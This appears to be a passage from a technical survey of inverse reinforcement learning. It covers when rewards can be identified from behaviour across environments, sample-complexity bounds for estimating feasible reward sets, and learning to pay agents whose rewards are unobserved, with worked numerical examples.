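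The environments can also differ only in the discount factor, as when a patient and an impatient agent with the same reward face the same choices. The two-state example passes this version of the test too. In experiments by Rolland and colleagues, all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions passed the general test. So did two versions of a 100-square grid with different amounts of random movement, and a single version of the grid with two discount factors. The observer knew the discount factors in these experiments, but observers seldom know the discount factors of people.

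### What no number of environments reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified from any number of environments if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A commuter may hate rain, for example, but their choice of route doesn't affect the weather. Adding a penalty for every rainy day lowers the total reward of every route equally, so it never changes their behaviour. Likewise, the colour of the robot's tile in the earlier chessboard example alternates whatever the robot does, so watching robots with different discount factors would not reveal a preference for white.

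This ambiguity may not matter for predictions. For example, the penalty for rain doesn't affect the commuter's choices in any city where they can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether every reward that fits two environments also gives the right policy in a third. For this to hold, adding the third environment's equations to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly the number of states. A larger increase means the agent's behaviour there would reveal something new about its reward.

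One experiment inferred the reward from an agent's choices in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never identifiable, and using more than four environments with different wind patterns revealed nothing more about it. A policy trained on the reward inferred from four environments was optimal under a new wind pattern. The paper suggests that four may have been enough because the wind could take only a few values.

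In a model of a company's investment decisions, with random shocks to productivity, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. The inferred reward still transferred to a company facing much larger shocks. Using the same two environments, Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward exactly, including the constant, by assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

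### Using a deadline

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment, because an agent making its last choice has no later rewards to consider. Suppose the two-state agent must stop after two choices. If it is in A for the last choice, it switches to B half the time, since staying and switching both have a reward of 0. If it is in A for the first choice, it switches 64 per cent of the time. The increase means that having one choice left is worth more in B than in A.

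Kim and colleagues found a condition on the graph of possible moves under which this works when every action has only one possible outcome. Cao and colleagues restate the condition and extend it to uncertain outcomes. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what the final state is worth. If the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough. If it can't stay put, there must be two loops through the starting state whose lengths, $R$ and $R'$, have no common factor above 1, and then a deadline of $d + RR'$ steps is enough.

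For example, suppose an agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The loops A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, and every state is within one step of A, so seven steps are enough. The chessboard robot does not meet the condition because all its loops have even lengths.

### An observer who picks the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) had already studied an observer with more control. The agent maximises the sum of a hidden reward, which stays the same across tasks, and a task reward that the observer knows. For instance, a driver might care about courtesy in every task and also earn points for parking in one of them.

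If the observer can choose the tasks, a perfect maximiser reveals its hidden reward quickly. In each state, the agent can stay for ever or leave for a reference state with a reward of 0. It stays if the hidden reward plus the task reward is positive. Suppose the hidden reward is 0.6 and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. The agent stays when the task reward is 0 or −0.5 and leaves when it is −0.75, so the hidden reward is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each demonstration halves the range, and after seven the midpoint is within 0.01 of the truth. Each demonstration covers all the states, so more states don't require more demonstrations. The task rewards set by the observer also give the hidden reward a scale, which a perfect maximiser's choices normally don't reveal.

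When someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes instead. The observer proposes a policy for each task, and the agent demonstrates its own only if the proposal loses more than $\epsilon$. The observer keeps a region of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre. Each correction cuts through the centre and shrinks the region. With $d$ unknown numbers in the reward, the observer makes at most

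$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes. For a tolerance of 0.1, that is 48 mistakes with two unknowns but over a thousand with ten. The observer may never learn the reward, however. If the same task keeps returning, one correction is enough to perform it well from then on, and nothing more comes to light.

### Which changes stay invisible

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogued which changes to a reward can't be detected from each of several kinds of data in a single environment. It allows the reward for a step to depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a commuter's usual turn leads into a jam one day in ten. A reward of −10 for a jam and 0 otherwise averages the same as a reward of −1 every day, so the commuter behaves the same under both. The paper calls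 this kind of change redistribution.

The catalogue covers comparisons as well as policies. In a comparison, someone judges which of two sequences of states and actions is better. Noisy comparisons follow the softmax rule with a known noise level.

| Unlimited data on | Invisible changes |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Softmax policies | Potential shaping and redistribution |
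| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with an equal potential in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of sequences of any length | Multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments other changes that preserve the order |

The table leaves out rewards for steps that can't happen, because they can't be inferred from any of these data. Comparisons of sequences of any length determine even the added constant, because some of them compare a single step with an empty sequence. Noise helps here, as it does with choices, because noiseless comparisons give only the order of the sequences.

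Data are sufficient for a particular use of the reward if all rewards that fit them give the same result in that use. By this standard, most of the data in the catalogue are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception. Someone who ranks outcomes A, B and C in that order might value them at 5, 3 and 0 or at 5, 1 and 0. B is better than an even chance of A or C under the first set of values, but worse under the second.

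Using an inferred reward in a new environment is much more demanding. If roadworks cause a jam every second day, the commuter's two possible rewards average −5 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an inferred reward any average wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This result requires rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can still cause failures like the one at the broken exit.

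### Acting without a unique reward

When data from other environments are unavailable, the observer can look for a decision that is acceptable under every remaining reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the set.

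Suppose the perfect maximiser always eats at restaurant A, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If A closes, an assistant who picks B could lose as much as 1, because C might be worth 1 and B nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between B and C limits the expected loss to 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. A loss of 0.5 is large on this scale, so the calculation mainly shows that the assistant should find out more before choosing. Learning that the agent prefers B to C would reduce the loss to zero.

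Another approach is to assume the reward has a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time, as when an animal explores, gets thirsty and then heads home. If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity arises at every step too. Shehab and colleagues assume the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each period as long as one constant reward explains the behaviour, and is guaranteed to find the smallest number of changes.

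In a simulated grid with five changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only 1.1 on average, because with so much uncertainty a history with fewer changes also fit the data.

Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the reward at every step combines a few unknown features, which means looking for a table of rewards with low rank. In new grids with barriers or sticky squares, policies based on the estimated rewards predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as policies based on the true reward, and better than two earlier methods did. The simulated reward combined two features, so the test favoured the assumption. If a real agent's reward changes often and irregularly, the simplest explanation will be wrong.

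### When another player is part of the environment

In a game, each player's behaviour is part of the other's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies an observer who is also a player. In its main application, a ranger commits to a pattern of patrols and sees how a poacher responds. The poacher chooses by softmax over each option's average reward under that pattern.

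Suppose the ranger and the poacher each spend half their time in the north and half in the south. The poacher may be indifferent between the two areas, or it may be avoiding the ranger, who is equally likely to be in either. A ranger who wrongly concludes that the poacher is indifferent might patrol only the north to save on driving. If the poacher values avoiding the ranger at 1 and has a noise level of 1, it will then go north only 27 per cent of the time, and the ranger will meet it about half as often as before.

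A longer record of the same patrols wouldn't help. Let $x$ be the poacher's advantage from going north instead of south when the ranger is in the north, and $y$ the same advantage when the ranger is in the south. If the ranger patrols both areas equally, we learn only that $0.5x+0.5y=0$. If the ranger patrols the north 80 per cent of the time, this poacher goes north 35 per cent of the time, which gives $0.8x+0.2y=-0.6$. Solving the two equations gives $x=-1$ and $y=1$, so the poacher is avoiding the ranger.

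Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, whatever fixed policy the observer uses and however many responses it sees, no method can guarantee a loss below a certain positive level with probability above one half. Their algorithm instead chooses, in each round, the observer policy expected to reveal most about the other player's reward. The loss then shrinks towards zero at nearly the best possible rate.

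In simulations of a realistic anti-poaching problem, Bergerault and colleagues found that this algorithm did about as well as or better than every alternative they tried, including picking patrols at random. The theory assumes that the poacher responds only to the current patrol pattern, but a poacher who realised that the ranger was learning might act to mislead the ranger. The results also cover only games without changing states, and how to choose informative policies in games with many steps is still an open problem.

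## How many observations are needed, from 2021

Many rewards fit a perfect maximiser's behaviour, however long the observer watches, so an estimate of its reward has no definite target to converge to. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, therefore estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set. The agent's policy and the transition probabilities determine this set completely, so an observer can ask how many observations it takes to estimate it to within a given error. Similar counts exist for bandits and threshold decisions, but in a Markov decision process the observer also has to learn where each action leads.

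### Comparing two sets of rewards

Most of this work studies tasks that last a fixed number of steps, $H$. A reward fits a perfect maximiser exactly when it has the form

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a] - A_h(s,a),$$

where $h$ is the step, $V$ is any function of state and step that is zero after the last step, and $A$ is zero for actions the agent takes and zero or positive for the rest. The first two terms are potential shaping applied to a reward of zero. The third is a penalty, of any size, on the actions that the agent avoids. Trying every $V$ and $A$ produces the whole set.

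To use the formula, the observer needs to know which actions the agent takes and where every action leads, including the ones the agent never takes. If the observer has only estimates of these, the resulting set of reward functions is only as accurate as the estimates.

The distance between two rewards is usually their largest difference across all states, actions and steps. To compare the true set of rewards with the estimated set, researchers use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

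For example, suppose the only unknown is how much more a commuter likes the bus than the train, and every difference from 0 to 1 fits the commuter's choices. An estimate from 0.1 to 1 is at a distance of 0.1 from the set of values that fit. An estimate from −1 to 1 contains every value that fits, but its distance is 1, because −1 is 1 away from 0, the nearest value that fits.

### When the observer can query any state

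Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the observer very generous access. It can pick any state, action and step, and see both where the action leads and what the agent would have done. Suppose a method always gets within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that on some problem its expected number of queries is at least a constant times

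$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theorem covers errors up to 1/64 and failure probabilities up to 1/32, with at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps.

A simplified example shows where the factors come from. A commuter always takes the bus. Both bus and train lead to either a good place or a bad one, where the commuter then stays, collecting 1 or −1 at each of about $H$ remaining steps. If the train's chance of reaching the good place is one percentage point higher, the train is worth $0.02H$ more, and the bus must have an immediate reward that makes up for it. An error in the probability therefore causes an error about $2H$ times as large in the reward. The error in a frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so getting the reward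 to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $H^2/\epsilon^2$ queries. The observer has to do this for every combination of state, action and step, which multiplies the count by $SAH$. (If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the observer can pool the steps, and one factor of $H$ disappears.)

In the bracket, the $\log(1/\delta)$ term comes from the required confidence, and the $S$ term comes from estimating the whole set of rewards. An action may lead to any of $S$ states, and the set contains rewards that favour many different combinations of states. The observer therefore needs an accurate estimate of the entire distribution of next states, which takes about $S$ times as many queries as estimating a single probability.

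The table shows the value of the expression, without the constant, for a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 1 per cent.

| Problem | Queries |
|---|---|
| As described | 10 billion |
| Failure probability of 0.01 per cent | 13 billion |
| 8 actions | 20 billion |
| 20 states | 34 billion |
| Error of 0.005 | 40 billion |
| 24 steps | 81 billion |
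| 1,000 states | 69 trillion |

A simple method achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It queries every combination of state, action and step equally often and stops when its confidence bounds are narrow enough. But the constants and logarithmic factors are large. For an error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the expression gives 90 million queries, while Metelli and colleagues guarantee only that the method needs no more than roughly 15 billion.

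Nearly all of these queries go toward learning the environment rather than the agent's policy. The feasible set depends on which actions the agent ever takes, not how often it takes them. If the agent always acts the same way in a given state and step, observing it once in each state at each step reveals its entire policy, which takes 120 queries in the small problem. An observer who already has a good model of the environment, such as a simulator, therefore has a far easier task than the table suggests.

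Adding assumptions about the reward makes the set smaller, but it can also make the set impossible to estimate this way. Suppose the bus gets the commuter to work on time 51 per cent of the time and the train 50 per cent, and the observer assumes that only being on time or late matters. Since the commuter takes the bus, they must like being on time at least as much as being late. If the observer puts the bus at 49 per cent instead, they will conclude the opposite. If the observer also allows a reward for taking the bus itself, a reward of 0.02 is enough to keep "on time 1, late −1" in the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues found the same problem when they required rewards to stay constant over time or required the agent's action to be better than the others by a fixed margin. They conclude that estimating the transitions and then computing the set may not work in these cases, but not that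 such rewards are unlearnable.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already derived a minimum of order $S\log S$ observations, but for picking one reward from a finite list.

### Exploring without free queries

Outside a simulator, an observer can't jump to whichever state it likes. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer that has to travel through the environment and can ask what the agent would do only in the states it reaches. Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a confidence interval for the reward of every action in every state. Before each batch of exploration, it works out which route would most reduce the uncertainty relevant to policies that might still be optimal.

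"Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that order $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough in the worst case, which matches the paper's bound for uniform queries. The guarantee covers the performance, measured from the starting state, of policies trained on the estimated rewards. A second bound is lower when the actions the agent avoids are clearly worse than the ones it takes.

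The simulations measured how many samples each method needed to bring the loss below 40 per cent of the difference between the best and worst policies, which is a lenient target. In an environment with four long paths, AceIRL took about 10,800 samples and random exploration took 17,800. A simpler version of AceIRL that headed only for the most uncertain states took 24,200. Uniform queries needed only 1,900, so having to travel through the environment added thousands of samples even with good planning. In three small environments from the 2021 paper, AceIRL did about as well as random exploration or slightly better.

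Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) object to the way AceIRL measures success. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, they construct pairs of problems whose sets of rewards are far apart, even though Lindner and colleagues' measure puts the distance between them at zero.

### Working from a fixed record

Often the observer can neither query nor explore and has only a record that someone else collected. Zhao and colleagues give a guarantee for this case that holds whatever policy generated the record, as long as the record also shows what the agent would do in each state visited.

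How much the observer can learn depends on *coverage*, which is how well the record includes what a policy does when the observer wants to predict that policy's total reward. For each combination of state, action and step, the ratio is how often the policy reaches it divided by how often it appears in the record. The coverage coefficient $C^\star$ is the sum of these ratios divided by $HS$. If the policy takes a certain road on half of all mornings and that road appears in the record on one morning in a hundred, the ratio for that road is 50. If the road never appears in the record, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

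The method applies the formula for the feasible set to the estimated transitions, then subtracts a penalty from every reward, with the largest penalties for actions with few observations. Suppose one action has a well-measured reward of 0.4 and a second has a true reward of 0.2, but a few observations give an estimate of 0.5. A machine trained on the raw estimates picks the second action. With a penalty of 0.4 on the second action and almost none on the first, it picks the first. The penalties ensure that, with high probability, no estimated reward is higher than the true reward with the same $V$ and $A$.

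What converges is the value of the chosen policy under each estimated reward, averaged over the states that policy visits. For small errors, this takes at most order

$$\frac{H^4 S C^\star \log\mathcal{N}}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories, where $\log\mathcal N$ measures the variety of functions $V$ under consideration and is at most about $S$. The agent must be a perfect maximiser. If it chooses at random among equally good actions and the observer sees only one choice at a time, each of those actions must also have at least a minimum probability.

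Zhao and colleagues conclude that the inverse problem is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed record, since $\log\mathcal N$ is the main extra factor. Their lower bound supports the dependence on $S$ only when there are at least as many actions as states, a condition that is unusual. Their theorem for an observer who can explore requires $\epsilon \le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, which means an error below $5\times10^{-20}$ in the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 12 steps.

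### What a one-sided record leaves open

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, look more closely at the actions missing from a record. No amount of data reveals where those actions lead, so the observer generally can't learn the feasible set. The observer can learn a smaller set inside it, made up of the rewards that fit wherever the missing actions lead, and a larger set containing it, made up of the rewards that fit for at least one possibility.

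Suppose a student always studies and always passes, and there is no record of what happens to a student who goes to a party instead. Here are three candidate rewards.

| Study | Party | Pass | Fail | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 | 0 | Always |
| −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Only if partygoers pass at most 90% of the time |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Never |

The first reward is in both sets, the second only in the outer set, and the third in neither. The second, in which the student dislikes studying but wants to pass, is the most natural account, but the student's own record can't confirm it. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this always happens when the record contains only the agent's own behaviour and the agent never varies its actions. Every reward in the inner set then gives the agent's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative, so the observer can't be sure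 the agent ever gave up immediate reward for later gain. They note that this makes the method little better than copying the agent. A few records of other people going to parties would help more than any number of extra records of the student.

The algorithm PIRLO estimates both sets so that, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them, even with limited data. It can therefore check a reward produced by another method and report that the reward fits, that it doesn't, or that the data are insufficient to decide. This guarantee adds a term that grows with $H^6$ to the bound on the number of trajectories.

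The number of trajectories needed from the agent itself doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, because they only have to include every state the agent visits. If the rarest state occurs in 1 per cent of trajectories, about 300 trajectories will include it with 95 per cent probability.

### Large state spaces and degrees of fit

A driver's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a required number of observations that grows with the number of states is useless for a problem like driving. Researchers often handle such problems by describing each state and action with $d$ known features and assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that, even under this assumption, estimating the feasible set requires a number of observations of the agent that grows at least in proportion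 to the number of states. This holds even if the agent always takes the same action in a given state and the observer can query it in any state. The observer can't tell directly from the features which action the agent takes in a state that hasn't been checked, and that action helps determine which rewards fit.

They propose to measure how well a reward fits instead of asking only whether it does. Let $J^*(r)$ be the most that any policy could earn under reward $r$, and $J^{E}(r)$ what the agent's policy earns. The *non-compatibility* of $r$ is

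$$J^*(r) - J^{E}(r),$$

the amount the agent would be losing if $r$ were its reward. It is zero exactly when $r$ is in the feasible set. Their example is someone who always eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
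| Candidate 3 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three candidates, although the first is nearly right. Under the new measure, the first passes and the second fails at any threshold between 0.01 and 2. The third also passes, even though it reverses cake and soup, because someone who eats only muffins reveals nothing about either. The measure makes estimation easier but does not reduce the ambiguity.

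A reward's non-compatibility is essentially the regret that Nekipelov and colleagues computed for each possible value of a click, applied to whole reward functions. To calculate it, the algorithm CATY-IRL explores the environment to estimate $J^*(r)$ and uses the agent's trajectories to estimate $J^{E}(r)$. Both are totals from the start of the task, so states that are hard to reach barely affect them. The estimates of non-compatibility converge for all candidate rewards at once. With linear features, this takes order $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ trajectories of the agent and $H^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes of exploration, regardless of the number of states. For 10 features, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 5 million trajectories and 3 billion episodes, ignoring constants and additional logarithmic factors. Lazzati and colleagues call the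 linear assumptions too strong for many real applications, and they did not test the algorithm on data.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to agents that make mistakes, provided the observer knows a range for how much reward the agent loses in total. The rates stay the same. With a fixed record, the method must again allow for everything the missing actions might lead to. The paper leaves the combination of fixed records and linear features for future work.

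*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that estimating the feasible set from an optimal agent and additional imperfect ones takes more samples than estimating it from the optimal agent alone.

### Rates for softmax agents

An observer who knows the reward of one reference action in each state can estimate a single reward function for a softmax agent, instead of a set. The economists' calculation then splits into two standard prediction tasks. A classifier estimates the choice probabilities from the record, and repeated regression solves the equations for the state values. The observer starts with a guess for every state's value, uses the recorded transitions to predict the value of the state that follows the reference action, puts that prediction into the equations to get a new guess, and repeats. With a discount factor of 0.9 and accurate regressions, 44 rounds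 reduce the error in the first guess to 1 per cent of its original size.

This works only because softmax choice relates log probabilities to values, which also makes the result sensitive to rare actions. After 10,000 visits to a state, the estimated log probability of an action is typically off by 0.01 if the agent takes it half the time, but by about 0.1 if the agent takes it 1 per cent of the time. These errors can also accumulate over future steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error in the reward can be up to 20 times the largest error in any log probability. The calculation is therefore most reliable when the agent often takes the action whose reward is known.

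*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a $1/n$ rate for agents that get a bonus for randomness and whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. States and actions can be continuous. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities of whole trajectories converges at this rate. The paper also gives a $1/n$ rate for the reward weights. In standard statistical models, that is the rate for the squared error, so the weights themselves converge like $1/\sqrt n$.

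For the earlier softmax agent with a noise level of 2, increasing the choices observed from 100 to 10,000 reduces the divergence by a factor of 100, from about 0.01 to 0.0001. The typical error in an estimated gap falls only by a factor of 10.

As in the bound from Hong and colleagues, a small divergence guarantees little about the reward when some choices are rare, and it puts no limit on the error when the features can express potential shaping.

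Other recent results for such agents concern different quantities:

- *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns to the feasible set, for players in a game who value randomness. It bounds the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, and the number of samples it needs rises when the features are nearly redundant.
- *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses estimated rewards to predict how well policies will do in a new environment. The main term in its error bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is larger if the original behaviour reveals little about some of the structure behind the rewards, or if the new policy often visits states where the rewards are poorly estimated.
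- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the observer choose the transition probabilities under which it watches the agent. With a limited budget of demonstrations, the aim is a reward that works across a whole class of environments, again assuming that the reward is linear in known features.

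## Paying an agent whose algorithm is unknown, from 2023

An observer can use discounts to estimate how much a diner prefers one restaurant to another. If the diner still goes to A when B takes $1 off the bill, but goes to B when it takes $3 off, A is worth between $1 and $3 more to the diner than B. The observer can use payments in the same way with other agents, and needs to see only the offers and the choices.

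*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) develops this idea for an agent that knows its rewards. In each round, the observer offers a payment $\pi_a$ for each option $a$. The agent takes the option with the largest sum of reward and payment, $r_a+\pi_a$, and the observer sees which one it took. The observer usually cares which option the agent takes. For example, a clinic might pay patients to take their statins more regularly without knowing how much each patient minds the side effects.

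### Finding rewards that fit the offers

If the agent takes option $i$, then $r_i+\pi_i$ is at least as large as $r_a+\pi_a$ for every other option $a$. When the agent knows its rewards, the observer can use any list of rewards that satisfies these inequalities for all past rounds. An agent that is still learning makes mistakes, so there may be no such list. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), Dogan, Shen and Aswani therefore allow a shortfall $y_t$ in each round and look for the rewards with the smallest total shortfall:

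$$\min \sum_t y_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_{i_t}+\pi_{t,i_t}+y_t \ \ge\ r_a+\pi_{t,a}\quad\text{for every round } t \text{ and option } a.$$

This is a linear program. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and A is worth 2 more than B. The observer offers nothing for A and three different payments for B. Let $d$ be the observer's estimate of how much more A is worth than B.

| Payment for B | Choice if the agent knows its rewards | What follows | Choice of a learning agent | Shortfall |
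|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $d \ge 1$ | B | $d-1$ if $d$ is above 1 |
| 1.5 | A | $d \ge 1.5$ | A | $1.5-d$ if $d$ is below 1.5 |
| 3 | B | $d \le 3$ | B | $d-3$ if $d$ is above 3 |

For the agent that knows its rewards, any $d$ between 1.5 and 3 fits with no shortfall. The learning agent makes a mistake at the first offer, and no $d$ fits all three of its choices. Its total shortfall is smallest, at 0.5, for any $d$ between 1 and 1.5. At the true value of 2 the shortfall is 1, so a single mistake in three choices is enough to exclude the right answer.

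Making more offers corrects this. With two options, the program settles on the value of $d$ at which the agent accepted less than $d$ to take B as often as it refused more than $d$. If the agent's mistakes become rare, its correct choices eventually outweigh them.

The payments also set the scale of the rewards, which choices alone could not determine when the noise level was unknown. If all the rewards double, the agent switches to B at a payment of 4 instead of 2. Adding the same amount to every reward still doesn't change the agent's choices, so Dogan and colleagues set the first option's reward to zero. The method assumes that the payments are large enough to overturn any preference and that a payment of 1 adds exactly 1 to an option's appeal. The second assumption would fail for a patient who feels insulted by an offer of money for taking medicine.

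### Why random offers expose wrong estimates

The guarantees rely on rounds in which the observer draws payments at random. Dogan and colleagues show that for any wrong estimate, some offers will reveal the error, and they distinguish three cases. In the table, options A and B are worth 5 and 3, and C is the reference option, with its reward fixed at zero.

| Wrong estimate for A, B, C | Case | Payments for A, B, C | Agent takes | Estimate predicts |
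|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 0 | Wrong favourite | 0, 0, 0 | A | B |
| 5, 1, 0 | Right favourite, largest error in another option | 0, 4, 6 | B | C |
| 8, 3, 0 | Right favourite, largest error in the favourite itself | 0, 0, 6 | C | A |

In the second and third cases, the payments make the option with the largest error compete with the reference option. A range of payments would do this, so a random offer has some chance of falling within it. The proof shows that if the largest error is $\beta$, this chance is at least $\alpha\beta^2$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

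For an agent that knows its rewards, one such offer is enough to rule out an estimate for good. After $\eta$ random offers for $n$ options, with rewards in a range of width $\rho$, Dogan and colleagues obtain

$$\Pr(\text{error} > \beta)\ \le\ \Big(\frac{2\rho}{\beta}\Big)^{n} e^{-\alpha(\eta-1)\beta^2}.$$

The first factor counts the wrong estimates to rule out, and the second limits the chance that a given wrong estimate is not ruled out. Ignoring logarithms, the bound requires a hundred times as many random offers to reduce the error tenfold. This is conservative. With two options, an offer rules out a wrong gap whenever the difference in payments falls between the wrong gap and the true one, and for small errors the chance of that is usually proportional to $\beta$ rather than $\beta^2$.

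The observer also wants to earn as much as possible, so most of the time it pays the agent just enough to choose the option it expects to be most profitable, plus a safety margin. Dogan and colleagues state that the observer's regret, measured against an observer who knows all the average rewards, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log T}$ over $T$ rounds.

That rate calls for some caution, because the safety margin shrinks only as random offers accumulate, and the policy makes a random offer in round $t$ with probability $m/t$. With $m=19$, that is about 108 random offers in 2,100 rounds but only about 240 in 2.1 million. Over that thousandfold increase in rounds, the stated bound on average regret falls by 96 per cent, but the margin would shrink by only 28 per cent.

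Dogan and colleagues simulated a clinic paying patients weekly over 40 years to take statins, with costs and preferences based on published data. Increasing $m$, the number of initial weeks with purely random offers, from 13 to 19 reduced the clinic's regret by about 71 per cent, but increasing it further to 26 raised regret slightly.

### Agents that pretend

An agent that understands the observer's policy can profit by acting on false rewards. In an example from the same paper, an agent values three options at 0, 4 and 3, and the observer values them at 1, 8 and 2. Both like the second option best, so the observer pays nothing and gets 8, while the agent gets 4.

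Now suppose the agent always acts as if the third option were worth 9.5. The observer must then pay about 5.5 for the second option, which leaves the observer with 2.5 and gives the agent 9.5. The agent's choices are all consistent with the false rewards, so the linear program recovers those instead of the true ones. Dogan and colleagues conclude that the observer cannot prevent this if it sees only choices. They consider it unlikely in practice that the agent would know the observer's rewards and policy, which it must know to gain the most.

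### An agent that is still learning

A learning agent sees the offers but has only estimates of its own rewards. Dogan and colleagues put no restriction on the form of its algorithm. Instead, they limit the chance $p_t$ that it fails to take the option that is truly best given the payments:

$$p_t \le k\sqrt{\frac{\log(2t)}{t}}.$$

The constant $k$ is at least 1. The condition applies only after an initial waiting period, which ends when the right-hand side falls below 1. This period lasts 142 rounds with $k=5$ and 729 with $k=10$. Before then, the condition would allow the agent to be wrong every time, so its choices might contain no information. With $k=5$, the agent may still have a 16 per cent chance of being wrong in round 10,000 and a 2 per cent chance in round one million.

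Because of these mistakes, even the true rewards have a shortfall. The observer can be confident of excluding estimates with an error above $\beta$ only when their shortfall is clearly larger. The proof measures the difference by

$$\lambda_t = a\,\beta^3\eta_t - b\sqrt{t\log(2t)},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the expected number of random offers since the waiting period and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The first term is the least shortfall to expect from such an estimate. It contains $\beta^3$ because the chance of exposing the error is at least proportional to $\beta^2$ and the resulting shortfall to $\beta$. The second term is the most shortfall to expect from the true rewards. Once $\lambda_t$ is positive,

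$$\Pr(\text{error}>\beta)\ \le\ \frac{2(2\rho)^n}{\beta}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda_t^2}{c\,t}\Big),$$

with another constant $c$. The estimator is therefore consistent if the observer makes enough random offers.

The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. The policy makes a random offer in round $t$ with probability proportional to $t^{-(1/2-w)}$, where $w$ is below 1/4, so the number of random offers $\eta_t$ grows like $t^{1/2+w}$. For $\beta^3\eta_t$ to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt t$, the allowed error $\beta$ can shrink no faster than $t^{-w/3}$, which is slower than $t^{-1/12}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the error tenfold takes more than $10^{12}$ times as many rounds. This is an upper bound on the error, and Dogan and colleagues do not prove that a faster rate is impossible.

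The same bound limits the observer's earnings. The observer's regret over $T$ rounds grows at most slightly faster than $T^{11/12}$, so even if the relationship lasts a million times as long, the guaranteed limit on average loss per round falls only to about a third of its earlier value.

### Which algorithms qualify

Dogan and colleagues prove that one learning algorithm meets the condition under their payment policy. At step $t$, with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, an agent using this algorithm picks an option at random. Otherwise it picks the option with the highest estimated reward plus payment.

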